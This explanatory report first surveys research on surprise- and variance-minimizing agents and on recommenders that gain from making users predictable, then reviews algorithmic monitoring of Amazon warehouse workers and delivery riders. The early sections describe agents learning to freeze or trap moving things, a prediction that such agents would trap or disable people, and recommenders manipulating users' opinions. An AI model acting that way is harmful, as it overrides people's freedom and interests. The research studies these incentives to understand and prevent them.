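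A controller that eliminated all its own errors would reduce its penalty by 1. Locking the thermostat would reduce it by 4, so the controller gains more by keeping people from changing the setting than it could by controlling the temperature better.

If the controller can react to people, it doesn't need a lock to keep the temperature the same. People can still press the buttons, but whenever someone turns the heating up by one degree, the controller can cool the room by one degree.

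The penalty in this example is on variance in the *state of the world*. A risk-averse agent instead maximizes its average reward minus some multiple of the variance in that *reward*. If the controller's reward is the same whatever the temperature, people can change the setting without affecting that reward. If its reward depends on the energy bill, someone who turns up the heating on some days and not others makes the reward vary, so the controller again has a reason to stop her.

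*Surprise* depends on what the agent expects. If its model gives an observation $s$ the probability $p(s)$, the surprise is $-\log p(s)$, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Suppose people turn the heating up at 9 a.m. and down at 5 p.m. every day. The temperature varies a lot, but there is very little surprise under a model that takes the time of day into account. The routine produces more surprise than a constant temperature under a model that only records how often each temperature occurs.

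When the temperature follows a normal distribution, its average surprise is half the logarithm of its variance, plus a constant. In the office, perfect control would lower the average surprise by $\tfrac12\ln(5/4)$, or about 0.11, and locking the thermostat would lower it by $\tfrac12\ln 5$, or about 0.80. Locking the thermostat would therefore reduce a penalty on surprise about seven times as much as perfect control would, compared with four times as much for a penalty on variance.

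A state-variance penalty penalizes the agent for people's behavior whenever that behavior adds to variation in the state. A surprise penalty does so whenever the agent's model fails to predict the behavior, and a reward-variance penalty does so only if the behavior affects the reward.

### Agents that seek the familiar

The best-known method for penalizing surprise is *surprise-minimizing reinforcement learning* (SMiRL), which Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) introduced. They took the idea from living things, which work to keep their surroundings orderly. People, for example, build houses for shelter from the weather.

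During each episode, the agent fits a probability distribution $p_\theta$ to the states it has visited so far. Its reward is the log probability of the new state under that distribution:

$$r(s_t) = \log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t).$$

Familiar states earn more than unfamiliar ones. The agent also observes the distribution's current parameters, so it can plan how its actions will change what counts as familiar later. In one test, the agent accepted more surprise early on while it searched for the door to a room that its pursuers couldn't enter. (It needed an extra reward for exploring to discover that the room was worth finding.)

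In a world where nothing happens by itself, such an agent could earn a high reward by standing still. Berseth and colleagues therefore tested it in *unstable* environments, where disruptive new things happen even if the agent does nothing. In Tetris, it learned to play almost perfectly without any reward for clearing rows or surviving. It also learned to dodge fireballs in the video game Doom, and a simulated humanoid robot learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff. Agents that sought novelty got worse at these games as training went on.

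In all these tests, the surprising events were bad for the player, so a designer would also want to prevent them. In an office, many surprises come from people doing what they have every right to do. Berseth and colleagues suggest that the method might help with badly specified rewards, because it discourages unusual behavior that the designer probably didn't intend. Side-effect penalties have the same purpose. But the formula scores the state of the world, not the agent's behavior, so the agent also loses reward when a person does something unusual.

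They add that the choice of state representation strongly influences what such an agent does. If a designer left people out of the agent's observations, the agent would not be penalized for their behavior, but it would not be penalized for harming them either.

### Catching and stopping what moves

Later experiments included things that move on their own. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) introduced a grid world called Butterflies, where an agent can catch butterflies that fly around at random. The agent's model records how often each square has contained a butterfly. A butterfly keeps turning up in new squares until the agent catches it.

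On a map of 32 by 32 squares, a surprise-minimizing agent learned to catch butterflies without any reward for doing so. A random agent caught few, and a surprise-maximizing agent learned to avoid them. In a maze where nothing else moved, the surprise-minimizing agent stood still.

The evidence is weaker on a map of 10 by 10 squares, where a random agent also catches most of the butterflies. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) repeated this version with 15 random seeds in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*. SMiRL caught an average of 2.71 butterflies per episode, and a random walker caught 2.29. Their own agent, rewarded for novelty, caught 3.47, mainly because having fewer butterflies left counted as a new situation. Catching butterflies is therefore not enough to show that an agent is minimizing surprise. The large map provides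 stronger evidence because reversing the objective there also reversed the behavior.

An agent that sees only part of the world has another option, which is to look away. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, placed agents in a world with an empty room and a room full of moving particles. The agent sees only a small area around itself, and it can permanently stop a particle by tagging it. The researchers compared several objectives, including these three:

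| What the agent is rewarded for | What it did |
|---|---|
| Familiar observations (SMiRL) | Often hid in the empty room and left the particles moving |
| Information about the current state | Found the particles and watched them, but didn't stop them |
| Familiar beliefs about the world, including parts it can't see (IC2) | Found the particles and stopped them |

IC2 is the researchers' own method. The agent maintains a belief $q_t$ about the state of the world, and $\bar q$ is the average of its beliefs so far in the episode. Its reward is the negative of a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

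$$r_t = -\mathrm{KL}(q_t \,\|\, \bar q).$$

Hiding no longer helps, because the agent knows the particles are still moving in the other room and becomes less certain where they are. Once it has stopped them, it knows where they are without looking. In a 3D room, an IC2 agent approached a bouncing box and froze it. In Doom, it turned in circles and shot monsters. Again, it received no reward for either behavior.

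Rhinehart and colleagues point out that an agent can reduce uncertainty without preventing change. If its only objective is to be certain of the current state, it has no reason to prevent changes it can predict, but it does have one if its objective also includes keeping its beliefs the same. In their example, an agent finds a goat that has wandered out of view and then builds a fence around it.

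They warn that several such robots in one place would probably learn to trap or disable each other. Among living things, an agent might learn to trap or destroy them, unless cooperation reduced its uncertainty more. This is a prediction, since the tests contained only particles, a box and video-game monsters. The environments also made control easy, because tagging a particle was one of only six actions and stopped it permanently. The tests do show that agents can learn to reduce surprise through such control without a designer rewarding it directly.

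A possible improvement is to separate the surprise that an agent could eliminate by learning from the surprise that would remain however much it learned. Furutanpey and Dustdar reward their agent for the first and penalize it for the second. Their target for a state $s$ and action $a$ is

$$U(s,a) = I(s,a) - \lambda H(s,a),$$

where $I$ is how much the agent expects to learn about how the world works, and $H$ is the unpredictability that would be left if it already knew. At first, the agent has a reason to observe people and learn their habits. Once it has learned what it can, $I$ is close to zero and only the penalty remains. People are never completely predictable, so the agent would then favor actions that lead to less unpredictable human behavior.

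### Energy prices for an office

In *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021) applied surprise minimization to the behavior of simulated office workers. They wanted workers to use less electricity when it is scarce. As power grids rely more on wind and sun, suppliers can't always raise output to meet demand, so demand has to shift. A research group had proposed an experiment in which office workers would compete over their energy use in a game, with a learning agent setting hourly prices. Each trial in a real office would be expensive, so the researchers first tested the agent in a simulation.

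Each step of the simulation is one day. The agent receives the utility's prices and sets its own prices for the workers, who then shift their consumption to make it as cheap as possible. The agent's aim is to minimize what the building pays the utility. Its energy reward depends on the logarithm of that cost, $\log(d^{\top} g)$, where $d$ is the demand in each hour and $g$ the utility's price. (The paper prints this without the minus sign needed for a lower cost to earn more.)

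To this the researchers added a SMiRL reward with weight $\alpha$:

$$r_{\text{combined}} = r_{\text{energy}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{SMiRL}}, \qquad r_{\text{SMiRL}} = -\sum_h \left[\ln \sigma_h + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x_h - m_h}{\sigma_h}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $x_h$ is the energy used in hour $h$ of the day, and $m_h$ and $\sigma_h$ are the mean and standard deviation for that hour so far.

The state in this formula is the workers' consumption. Suppose they use 10 units in a typical hour, with a standard deviation of 2. If one day they use 16 units to meet a deadline, the second term is $\tfrac12 \times (6/2)^2 = 4.5$. At the best weight the researchers found, $\alpha = 0.12$, the agent loses 0.54 in reward. Because the energy reward is logarithmic, a 72% increase in the day's energy bill would reduce its reward by the same amount. The agent also loses 0.54 if the workers use only 4 units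 because half the office is out sick.

Arnold and colleagues say they intend this. They write that minimizing the agent's surprise is equivalent to having it "minimize peoples' change in energy usage across days", and they give two reasons. The first is that some stability is good for people, because the agent then adjusts their habits within a stable system instead of forcing them to make sense of an unstable one. The second is that people behave predictably on the whole, so rewarding familiar states might help the agent learn faster.

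The simulation supports the second reason. With the SMiRL reward, the agent reached its best energy reward after about 50,000 steps, rather than the 110,000 or so it needed without it, and both versions ended with the same reward. The workers' consumption was also steadier throughout. Each step is a day, so 50,000 steps would take about 137 years in a real office, which explains why learning speed mattered so much to the researchers.

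The SMiRL reward helped only when its weight $\alpha$ was neither too small nor too large. At $\alpha = 0.01$ it made no real difference, and at 0.25 or above the agent did worse than without it and settled on a poorer pricing policy. The researchers suspect that too much surprise minimization hinders exploration.

Both versions of the agent moved consumption out of the expensive hours, but much of it went to the period just before prices rose. The researchers acknowledge that such peaks would be bad for the grid if many buildings did the same. They argue that the energy reward is at fault, since it doesn't count this effect, and that the agent achieved its goal of a stable environment. They suggest changing the reward so that the agent spreads consumption over the cheaper hours.

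The study gives less support to the first reason, that stability is good for people. Workers who face wildly changing prices can't plan, and a designer could deal with that by penalizing changes in prices. The SMiRL reward instead penalizes changes in what the workers do, and keeping their consumption steady can conflict with keeping prices steady. On a hot day when everyone wants more cooling, holding consumption at its usual level may require an unusually high price. The simulated workers have no deadlines, illnesses or hot afternoons, so the simulation can't measure what they would give up for steadier consumption. The agent can't cut anyone off, though, and can only make unusual consumption more expensive.

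### Making users easier to predict

A system can also gain from making people predictable without any penalty on variance, if its reward depends on how accurately it predicts them. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, start from the standard breakdown of a forecaster's expected squared error:

$$\text{error} = \sigma^2 + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

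The first term, $\sigma^2$, is the randomness in people's own behavior, and the last two come from the model and the limited data behind it. A forecaster who only observes people can't reduce $\sigma^2$, but a platform that also influences its users can. If it predicts that a user will buy five things and she would have bought two, the squared error is 9. If it persuades her to buy four, the error falls to 1, though the model hasn't improved.

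This is worst when the predicted outcome is bad for the user. Shmueli and Tafti describe a stress-reduction app that buys predictions of its users' mental health risk from a platform. The app's maker wants to help high-risk users, but the platform can lower its prediction error by making sure they become ill. Shmueli and Tafti say they offer no new evidence that platforms do such things.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) shows how to look for such incentives in a diagram of causes and effects. A system may have a *control incentive* on a variable if a path of arrows leads from its decision through that variable to its reward. A social media algorithm selects posts, the posts influence a user's opinions, and her opinions influence what she clicks on. If the algorithm is rewarded for clicks, the path from its decision to its reward runs through her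 opinions. The paper quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that such an algorithm "changes you in a way that makes you more predictable".

One proposal is to reward a recommendation algorithm for the clicks that a model predicts from the user's original opinions, so that changing her opinions would not increase its reward. However, the prediction must exclude the effects of changing her opinions, which is hard to ensure if the training data come from people whose opinions the algorithm has already changed.

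A path in a diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive *present* if the behavior would improve performance, *revealed* if the learning algorithm would find the behavior with enough training, and *pursued* if the system does it. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data, such as a recommender changing its users. Such a shift can be good, as when a collision warning changes how people drive and so prevents the crash it predicted.

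They built two simple tests of whether a learning algorithm reveals an incentive that its designers meant to keep hidden. In the first, the system repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction is always zero. However, if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next step. That prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the next step easier to predict. The system is meant to minimize only its current error, so it passes if it keeps predicting zero.

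In the second test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns it 0.5 more now but 1 less on the next step. The designers set its discount factor to 0, so it should ignore the next step and always defect.

Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a system at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. With large populations, the systems often failed, although each copy was still trained only for immediate reward. Copies that happened to make their own future easier scored better, so the training kept them. Even without this selection, Q-learning, a common method, failed the second test in three of five runs, because the agent's current move tends to match its previous one, which makes cooperating look better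 than it is.

Moving the learners among several copies of the environment, so that they rarely benefited from changes they had caused, brought failures in both tests close to the original level. In a few settings, the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which showing people an article always increases their interest in its topic, and people who dislike what they see use the service less. Population-based training improved accuracy, but it also made users' interests change faster and further in systems that were more than 60% accurate. Below that, it caused less change than ordinary training, perhaps because weaker systems couldn't exploit the incentive. Moving the learners around didn't help here. The simulation assumed that the recommender influences users, so the result shows that a training method can increase such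 influence, but not that real news services have it.

Evidence about real recommenders is harder to get. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which changing recommendation algorithms affected users' moods, beliefs and preferences. This shows that recommenders can influence people, but not that any have learned to make people predictable. To show that, researchers would need access to a company's system, which companies rarely grant, and an estimate of how its users would have changed without it. The paper also notes that companies keep retraining and adjusting their recommenders to improve results. This could favor systems that influence users in the long run, much as population-based training did, even if each version optimizes only for the next click.

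They expect a related incentive in chatbots that learn from human ratings, since these chatbots can get higher ratings by influencing the people who rate them. But doing so doesn't necessarily make anyone more predictable.

More accurate recommendations may broaden what people choose. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) compares how several recommenders affect simulated purchases. The most accurate one broadened individual customers' purchases the most, although at first it reduced the variety of purchases across all customers combined.

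## Speed and idle-time indicators in warehouses

Employers can change what workers do more directly than the simulated pricing agent could. *Algorithmic management* is the use of software to assign, measure or rate people's work, or to discipline workers. The software computes *indicators*, numbers about a worker such as minutes without a scan, and a manager or another program acts on them. Delivery apps and cameras produce indicators too, but regulators and judges have examined the handheld scanners in Amazon's French warehouses in unusual detail.

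### How the scanners measured work

Amazon France Logistique runs Amazon's large warehouses in France. CNIL, the French data protection authority, investigated it after press reports and employee complaints. CNIL's account of the case, *Employee monitoring* (2024), explains that each warehouse worker uses a scanner to record tasks such as putting an item on a shelf or taking one off. The company stored the data from every scan and used them to calculate indicators of each worker's quality, productivity and inactivity.

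Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR* goes through the authority's full decision. In 2019, inspectors visited two warehouses, at Lauwin-Planque and Montélimar, which together had 2,714 employees and more than 3,000 temporary workers. Amazon divided the work into direct tasks (receiving, storing, picking and packing items), which the scanners could track from start to finish, and indirect tasks, such as moving bins or training a new colleague, which they could track only partly. Amazon said it tracked 43 indicators of quality alone for the direct tasks.

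The legal dispute was about three indicators:

- The *Stow Machine Gun* indicator recorded an error when a worker stored an item less than 1.25 seconds after scanning the previous one.
- *Idle time* recorded a period of about ten minutes or more without a scan.
- *Latency under ten minutes* recorded shorter interruptions, from one minute up to ten.

Suppose a worker putting away a box of identical phone cases scans two of them a second apart. The first indicator records an error. Later her scanner loses its connection for 12 minutes, which counts as idle time. She then comes back from lunch four minutes late, which counts as latency.

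The 1.25-second rule flags workers who scan two items too quickly to have handled both properly. A worker who stayed exactly at the limit would store 48 items a minute, a pace no one could keep up for long. The pressure to hurry came from other measures, because Amazon also used the scanner data to assess each worker's performance every week.

Supervisors could see a worker's latest error, the time of each scan, the number of items scanned in the past hour and any interruptions. Idle time appeared on their screens as a blue bar. According to Wolters Kluwer, Amazon told the authority that idle time typically had one of three causes: a technical fault, a worker who needed help mastering the task, or too many unauthorized breaks. The bar looked the same in all three cases, so a supervisor who wanted to know the cause had to ask, and the worker had to explain herself even if her scanner had failed.

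Amazon sent an "awareness letter" to workers who accumulated too much idle time, or whose performance fell by more than 10% from the week before. The letter was meant to start a discussion about retraining, but the authority found that disciplinary sanctions sometimes followed.

The 10% rule compares each worker's output with her own recent output, which makes it sensitive to variation. If a worker who normally handles 10,000 items a week handles 11,500 in a busy week and then returns to normal, her output has fallen by 13% and she qualifies for a letter, while a colleague who handles 8,000 every week doesn't. (The numbers are invented, and the rule may have allowed for changes in the work available.) The comparison by itself can't show whether she slowed down because she was tired, because she was ill or because the rush was over.

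### The regulator's reasons for the fine

On 27 December 2023 the authority fined the company €32 million under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Two of the law's requirements mattered most. First, an employer can process personal data without consent for a *legitimate interest*, such as running a warehouse safely, but only if the processing is necessary for that interest and doesn't do disproportionate harm to the people concerned. Second, the employer must limit the data to what the purpose requires, a principle called *data minimisation*.

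CNIL accepted that Amazon had a legitimate interest, and wrote that the heavy constraints on the business and its high performance targets could justify a scanner system. But it objected to how precisely Amazon measured the work. The 1.25-second rule let Amazon monitor the storing of items to the nearest second, and CNIL thought workers couldn't reasonably expect to be followed that closely. The two inactivity indicators meant that a worker might have to justify any interruption, however short.

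The authority also argued that Amazon didn't need these indicators because it already had many others in real time, for both individuals and groups. A supervisor could use those to spot a worker in difficulty or to move people to a busier task. For planning, training and weekly assessments, the authority thought weekly statistics would be enough. If a poorly trained worker keeps making the same mistake, those statistics will show it.

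Wolters Kluwer points out that the authority counted fear and anxiety among the costs to workers. The authority took this from an earlier opinion by European data regulators on legitimate interest, and combined it with a French labor-code rule that restrictions on workers' rights must be proportionate and justified by the nature of the task. This matters particularly for the inactivity indicators, because they can change what a worker does without a letter being sent or a sanction recorded. For example, she may skip a pause because she would have to explain it.

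Amazon kept all the data and indicators for 31 days, for both permanent and temporary workers. The authority considered this excessive for every purpose the company gave. It also found smaller violations. Until April 2020, the company hadn't made sure that temporary workers received its privacy policy. Signs about video surveillance lacked required information, and several people shared one weak password for the video software.

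In setting the amount, the authority considered how many people were affected (several thousand) and how continuous the monitoring was. It also reasoned that the constraints on workers contributed directly to Amazon's profits and gave the company an advantage over other online retailers.

### Amazon's defense

In a statement after the fine, Amazon called the conclusions "factually incorrect" and described warehouse management systems as standard in the industry. It said such systems help it balance work between teams. When orders peak, for example, people who normally store products can help with packing.

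The company said the 1.25-second indicator protected both customers and workers, because an employee who stores items too fast may not inspect them properly or take the time to reach and twist safely. It described idle time as a way to find "continued and abnormal failure" in the supply chain, including problems that could endanger people.

Both explanations are plausible. A jammed conveyor does show up as a group of idle scanners. But a supervisor can find the jam from the combined data for everyone who works beside the conveyor, without a month of records about each person. The company's explanation to the authority had also included unauthorized breaks, which the public statement doesn't mention. To justify tracking short interruptions, Amazon had told the authority that supervisors couldn't personally check whether thousands of workers were at their stations, which is a reason for monitoring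 people even if the indicators had other purposes too.

Amazon nevertheless announced that it would stop using the 1.25-second indicator and raise the idle-time threshold from 10 minutes to 30. According to Wolters Kluwer, it also told the authority that it would cut the storage period from 31 days to 7. The authority did not take these promises into account when deciding whether Amazon had broken the law, because none of the changes was in force when the inspectors came.

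Raising the threshold from 10 minutes to 30 would stop the indicator from flagging many ordinary pauses, such as a 12-minute walk to a distant toilet and back. The indicator would also take longer to detect a breakdown, so the company's willingness to triple the limit suggests that it didn't need this indicator to report every ten-minute stoppage.

### The Council of State's ruling

Amazon appealed in March 2024, as Reuters' *Amazon appeals $34.6 million fine by French regulator over staff monitoring* (2024) reported. On 23 December 2025, the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, held that all three indicators were lawful but upheld the finding that Amazon had stored the data too long. It reduced the fine to €15 million.

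According to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a digest of European court decisions, the court's central finding was that the indicators did not go beyond what the company's legitimate interests required and did not excessively infringe workers' rights to privacy or to healthy and safe working conditions. The court therefore disagreed with the authority about both necessity and harm.

The court's reasons depended on when each indicator was triggered. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* quotes the ruling at length in translation. The 1.25-second indicator applied to only one of the four direct tasks, storing items. It was meant to flag two actions in a "particularly short, possibly abnormal, interval of time", so that staff could find and correct mistakes. The court concluded that it didn't force anyone to work at a particular speed.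 The idle-time indicator was triggered only by more than ten consecutive minutes without a scan, so it didn't count shorter and more frequent pauses. It also didn't apply to the breaks workers are legally entitled to.

The court and the authority described the third indicator differently:

| Indicator | As CNIL described it | As the court described it, according to PPC Land |
|---|---|---|
| Stow Machine Gun | Error if an item is scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one | The same, and only while storing items |
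| Idle time | Scanner inactive for ten minutes or more | Scanner inactive for more than ten consecutive minutes during a direct task |
| Latency | Any interruption of one to ten minutes | Interruptions immediately before and after scheduled breaks |

The difference in the last row changes how the indicator affects a worker. If she stops for four minutes mid-morning to stretch her back, the system records latency under the authority's description. Under the court's description it records nothing, because no break is scheduled around that time and only leaving early for a break or returning late from one would count. The first version discourages pauses in general, while the second checks that people keep to the timetable, as a time clock would.

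The authority's full decision seems to support the narrower version. Wolters Kluwer, writing before the ruling, cites passages in which Amazon said that the scanners recorded short interruptions at "critical moments of the day", meaning the start and end of shifts and breaks. The authority's public summary omits this limit. *Employee monitoring* (2024), published by the EDPB, the board of EU data regulators, repeats the broader description, but it is based on the French authority's text and so isn't independent confirmation.

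The narrower description weakens the authority's claim that workers might have to justify even the shortest interruption, because they could stop for up to ten minutes in the middle of a shift without triggering either inactivity indicator. They might have to explain an 11-minute pause, though, and the indicator still records it the same way whether the scanner broke, a beginner was confused or the worker was resting. The court decided that Amazon may collect this information, but not that every recorded pause is a fault or that a particular worker deserved a warning.

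The court was stricter about storage. Amazon kept every indicator for 31 days, whether it used the data to reassign, advise or support workers, to plan, or to evaluate. Under the GDPR, the company has to prove that it needs the data, and the court found that it hadn't. According to PPC Land, the court called this serious negligence, given the volume of data. The violations concerning temporary workers and video surveillance, which Amazon hadn't contested, also counted toward the €15 million.

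The three indicators are therefore legal in France in the form the court described. The court's approval of the latency indicator depended on its limited scope, so an employer that counted every one-minute pause throughout the day couldn't rely on the same reasoning.

### Time off task in the United States

In its American warehouses, Amazon has used a measure called *time off task*, the total time in a shift when the system has no record of a worker doing her job. In 2022 the news site Motherboard published internal documents about JFK8, an Amazon warehouse in New York City. Under the policy in those documents, a worker could receive a written warning for 30 minutes of time off task in one day. Managers could fire anyone who reached 30 minutes on three separate days within a year, or 120 minutes in a single day.

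Unlike the French idle-time threshold, a daily total adds separate absences together. Two 15-minute absences make 30 minutes, which can lead to a warning even if each had an innocent cause. A worker who has lost 25 minutes to a faulty scanner therefore has a reason to put off going to the toilet, unless a manager has already removed those minutes from her record.

Amazon changed the measure in June 2021. It said it would average time off task over a longer period, and that the main purpose was to find problems with the tools people use, with underperformance a secondary concern. Averaging protects people from a single bad day. A worker with 40 minutes on one day and none on the next nine has an average of 4 minutes. Averaging does less for someone with a medical condition who needs an extra 20 minutes every day, because those minutes still add 20 to her average.

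Evidence about dismissals is older and less specific. In a letter reported by The Verge in 2019, a lawyer for Amazon said the company had dismissed about 300 full-time workers at a Baltimore warehouse for low productivity in roughly a year. The letter also described a system that generated warnings and terminations automatically, though Amazon said supervisors could override it. The figure covers low productivity of every kind, so it doesn't show how many people lost their jobs for pausing.

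### Pace and injury

A worker who can't pause may also get hurt. In December 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's labor committee, then chaired by Bernie Sanders, published a report on Amazon called *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"*. It found that in each of the previous seven years, Amazon's warehouse workers had been nearly twice as likely to be injured as workers in other companies' warehouses. It also found that Amazon's injury rate in 2023 was more than 30% above the industry average. This second gap is smaller because the average includes Amazon, which is large enough to raise it.

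Neither comparison isolates the effect of pace, since Amazon's warehouses could differ from others in their layout, robots or goods. The Senate report has more direct evidence from Soteria, an internal Amazon research project begun in 2020, which found a connection between how fast people worked and how often they were injured. Soteria recommended easing the discipline for missing speed targets, but according to the Senate staff, Amazon's leaders rejected this out of concern for productivity.

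Amazon replied that the report was factually wrong and relied on outdated documents and unverifiable anecdotes. It said that a second internal team had reviewed Soteria's analysis and found it unsound, and that its injury rates had improved since 2019. Amazon could settle much of this because it holds both the scan records and the injury records. An outside researcher with access to both could compare each worker's injury risk in faster and slower weeks.

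In a study published in 2023, researchers at the University of Illinois Chicago surveyed 1,484 workers from 451 Amazon facilities in 42 states. Of these, 41% said they had been injured at work there, and 69% said they had taken unpaid time off in the past month because of pain or exhaustion. The researchers recruited people through social media, and Amazon dismissed the results for that reason. Injured workers may well have been more willing to answer, so the percentages could be too high for the whole workforce. The survey is better evidence that these experiences are widespread than it is for the exact percentages, since the answers came from hundreds of sites.

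UNI Global Union, an international federation of unions, also surveyed Amazon workers about targets, monitoring and health, and published the results with extracts from more than 20,000 words of testimony. One worker said, in French, that the system in effect sets people up to fail. A union has a reason to choose the most critical quotations, and one remark can't show how many workers agree. But the remark describes a problem that a productivity figure can't reveal, because a worker who misses an impossible target gets the same low score as one who ignores a reasonable target.

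### Laws on quotas

Several American states have responded with laws about the quotas employers may set, rather than the data they may record, which was the issue under French data protection law. California's law took effect in January 2022 and New York's in June 2023. Both apply to large warehouse employers, require them to give workers a written description of any quota, and forbid quotas that prevent workers from taking meal and rest breaks or using the toilet. Quotas must also allow for the walk to the toilet and back, which can be long in a building the size of several football fields.

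Suppose a worker has an eight-hour shift with two paid ten-minute rest breaks and needs another 15 minutes for the toilet. That leaves 445 minutes for work. If each item takes her a minute at a safe speed, she can meet a quota of 445 items. At that speed she could meet a quota of 480 only by giving up every pause, so an employer who sets that quota can break the law without forbidding breaks.

Workers need data to prove such a case. In California, a worker who believes that a quota kept her from taking a break can ask for a description of the quota and the last 90 days of her own speed data. This need for data complicates the French concern about storage, because deleting individual records after a week protects workers from managers searching through them but can also remove the evidence that a target was impossible. One way to meet both needs would be to let workers see records that their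 supervisors no longer can.

California's labor commissioner announced the best-known penalty in June 2024, fining Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses, in Moreno Valley and Redlands, written notice of their quotas. The commissioner didn't have to show that anyone had missed a break, so the case provides little evidence about how well the ban on excessive quotas works.

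Amazon disputed the fine. It said that it has no fixed quotas and that it assesses people over a long period, relative to their whole site's performance. California defines a quota as a required speed or amount of work that a worker can be punished for missing, and Amazon argues that a comparison with colleagues doesn't meet that definition. A relative standard can be harder for a worker to deal with than a fixed one, because she can't know in advance how many items will be enough, and the number goes up if her colleagues skip their breaks to stay ahead.

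## Scores for absence and inattention in delivery, driving and office work

Delivery apps also rank workers against their colleagues, and a low rank can leave a rider with almost no work the following week. Italian courts and Italy's data regulator have examined two of these rankings closely. There is less evidence on cameras in delivery vans and keyboard tracking in offices, and some of it comes from journalists.

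### Deliveroo's reliability score

Until November 2020, Deliveroo's Italian riders could book sessions for the coming week in an online calendar, which opened to three groups of riders at different times every Monday. Riders with better scores got in earlier, and the rest chose from the sessions that were left. Three unions sued, and the court in Bologna described the system in an order signed on 31 December 2020 (Tribunale di Bologna, 2021). The last column of the table comes from one rider who had been in all three groups.

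| Calendar opens | Riders admitted | Hours he could book in a week |
|---|---|---|
| 11 a.m. | Best 15% | Up to 40 |
| 3 p.m. | Next 25% | 13 to 17 |
| 5 p.m. | Everyone else | 1 or 2, sometimes none |

The score had two parts. *Reliability* fell when a rider booked a session and didn't log in within 15 minutes of its start. *Participation* counted how often she was available between 8 and 10 p.m. from Friday to Sunday. The app checked her location, so she could log in only from inside the delivery zone.

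A rider who stayed home with a fever therefore lost as much of their reliability score as one who overslept. Because each group was a fixed percentage of riders, 60% would still have booked last even if every rider had become more reliable.

The two sides disagreed about late cancellations. Deliveroo said riders could cancel without penalty until a session began. But its website warned that if they canceled with less than 24 hours' notice, the day would count among the 14 used to calculate their statistics, which might fall as a result. The rider in the table said late cancellations had cut his reliability from 86% to 81%, which moved him from the second group to the third. Deliveroo never explained to the court exactly how it calculated the scores, and the judge held this against the company.

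Deliveroo argued that riders were self-employed, that booking was optional and that anyone could log in without a booking if a session was free. It added that a rider who was ill or on strike could log in and deliver nothing. The judge replied that the rider would still have to travel to the delivery zone, which a sick person may be unable to do and which defeats the purpose of a strike. Canceling a day ahead wouldn't help a striker either, because Deliveroo could then replace her.

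The most damaging evidence came from Deliveroo's own witness. The company had said that it didn't know, and didn't want to know, why a rider missed a session. But the witness said that if an accident kept a rider from working consecutive shifts, or if the app crashed, staff used a program to simulate her attendance so that her statistics didn't suffer. The judge concluded that Deliveroo could take reasons into account when it wanted to, and had chosen to ignore illness, childcare and strikes.

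The court found *indirect discrimination*, in which a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. It awarded the unions €50,000 and ordered Deliveroo, which had already abandoned the system, to publish the decision.

Under Italian law, the unions didn't have to show how many riders had lost work for striking or being ill. They needed only to present facts that suggested discrimination, and Deliveroo then had to disprove it. A union official testified that riders were reluctant to strike because they feared for their future shifts, and this is the evidence that the score changed what people did. Some accounts blame the wrong software. Fondazione Marco Biagi's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* calls the discriminatory algorithm Frank, but Deliveroo told the court that Frank assigned orders and had nothing to do with the statistics.

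### Foodinho's excellence score

Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish delivery company Glovo, gave riders an "excellence score" that determined who could book shifts first. Portolano Cavallo's *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence* lists the weights that the data regulator found in its first investigation. High-demand hours and "platform productivity" counted for 35% each, customer ratings for 15%, delivered orders for 10%, and ratings from restaurants and shops for 5%. To earn the 35% for high-demand hours, a rider had to choose at least five high-demand shifts within seven days.

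Italy's data protection regulator fined Foodinho €2.6 million in June 2021. According to Garante Privacy's *Abstract of Italian SA’s order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*, the company hadn't given riders meaningful information about how it scored them. It also lacked adequate safeguards for riders who wanted to contest an automated decision or have a person review it. The regulator ordered regular checks for errors and discrimination.

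A court in Milan annulled the fine as excessive because it equaled 7.29% of Foodinho's annual turnover, as Portolano Cavallo reports. Italy's highest court then held that a judge may change the amount of such a fine as well as annul it. It sent the case back, according to Giustizia Insieme's *Sanzioni privacy e poteri del giudice*.

When inspectors returned in 2023, the score had four parts. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) records how the company explained them. Each part runs from 0 to 5 and depends on how the rider compares with everyone else in the city. If the lowest raw value in the city is $x_{\min}$ and the highest is $x_{\max}$, a rider with the value $x$ gets

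$$5 \times \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}.$$

In a city where customer ratings run from 4 to 5, a rider rated 4.2 gets a score of 1, even though her customers may be happy with her. The formula stretches small differences in ratings so that the lowest-rated rider gets a zero.

The weights vary by city. In Florence they were

$$0.45\,C + 0.05\,N + 0.33\,R + 0.17\,H,$$

where $C$ is for delivered orders, $N$ for turning up to booked slots, $R$ for customer ratings and $H$ for working in high-demand slots. These slots covered six hours a week, usually dinner time on Saturday and Sunday.

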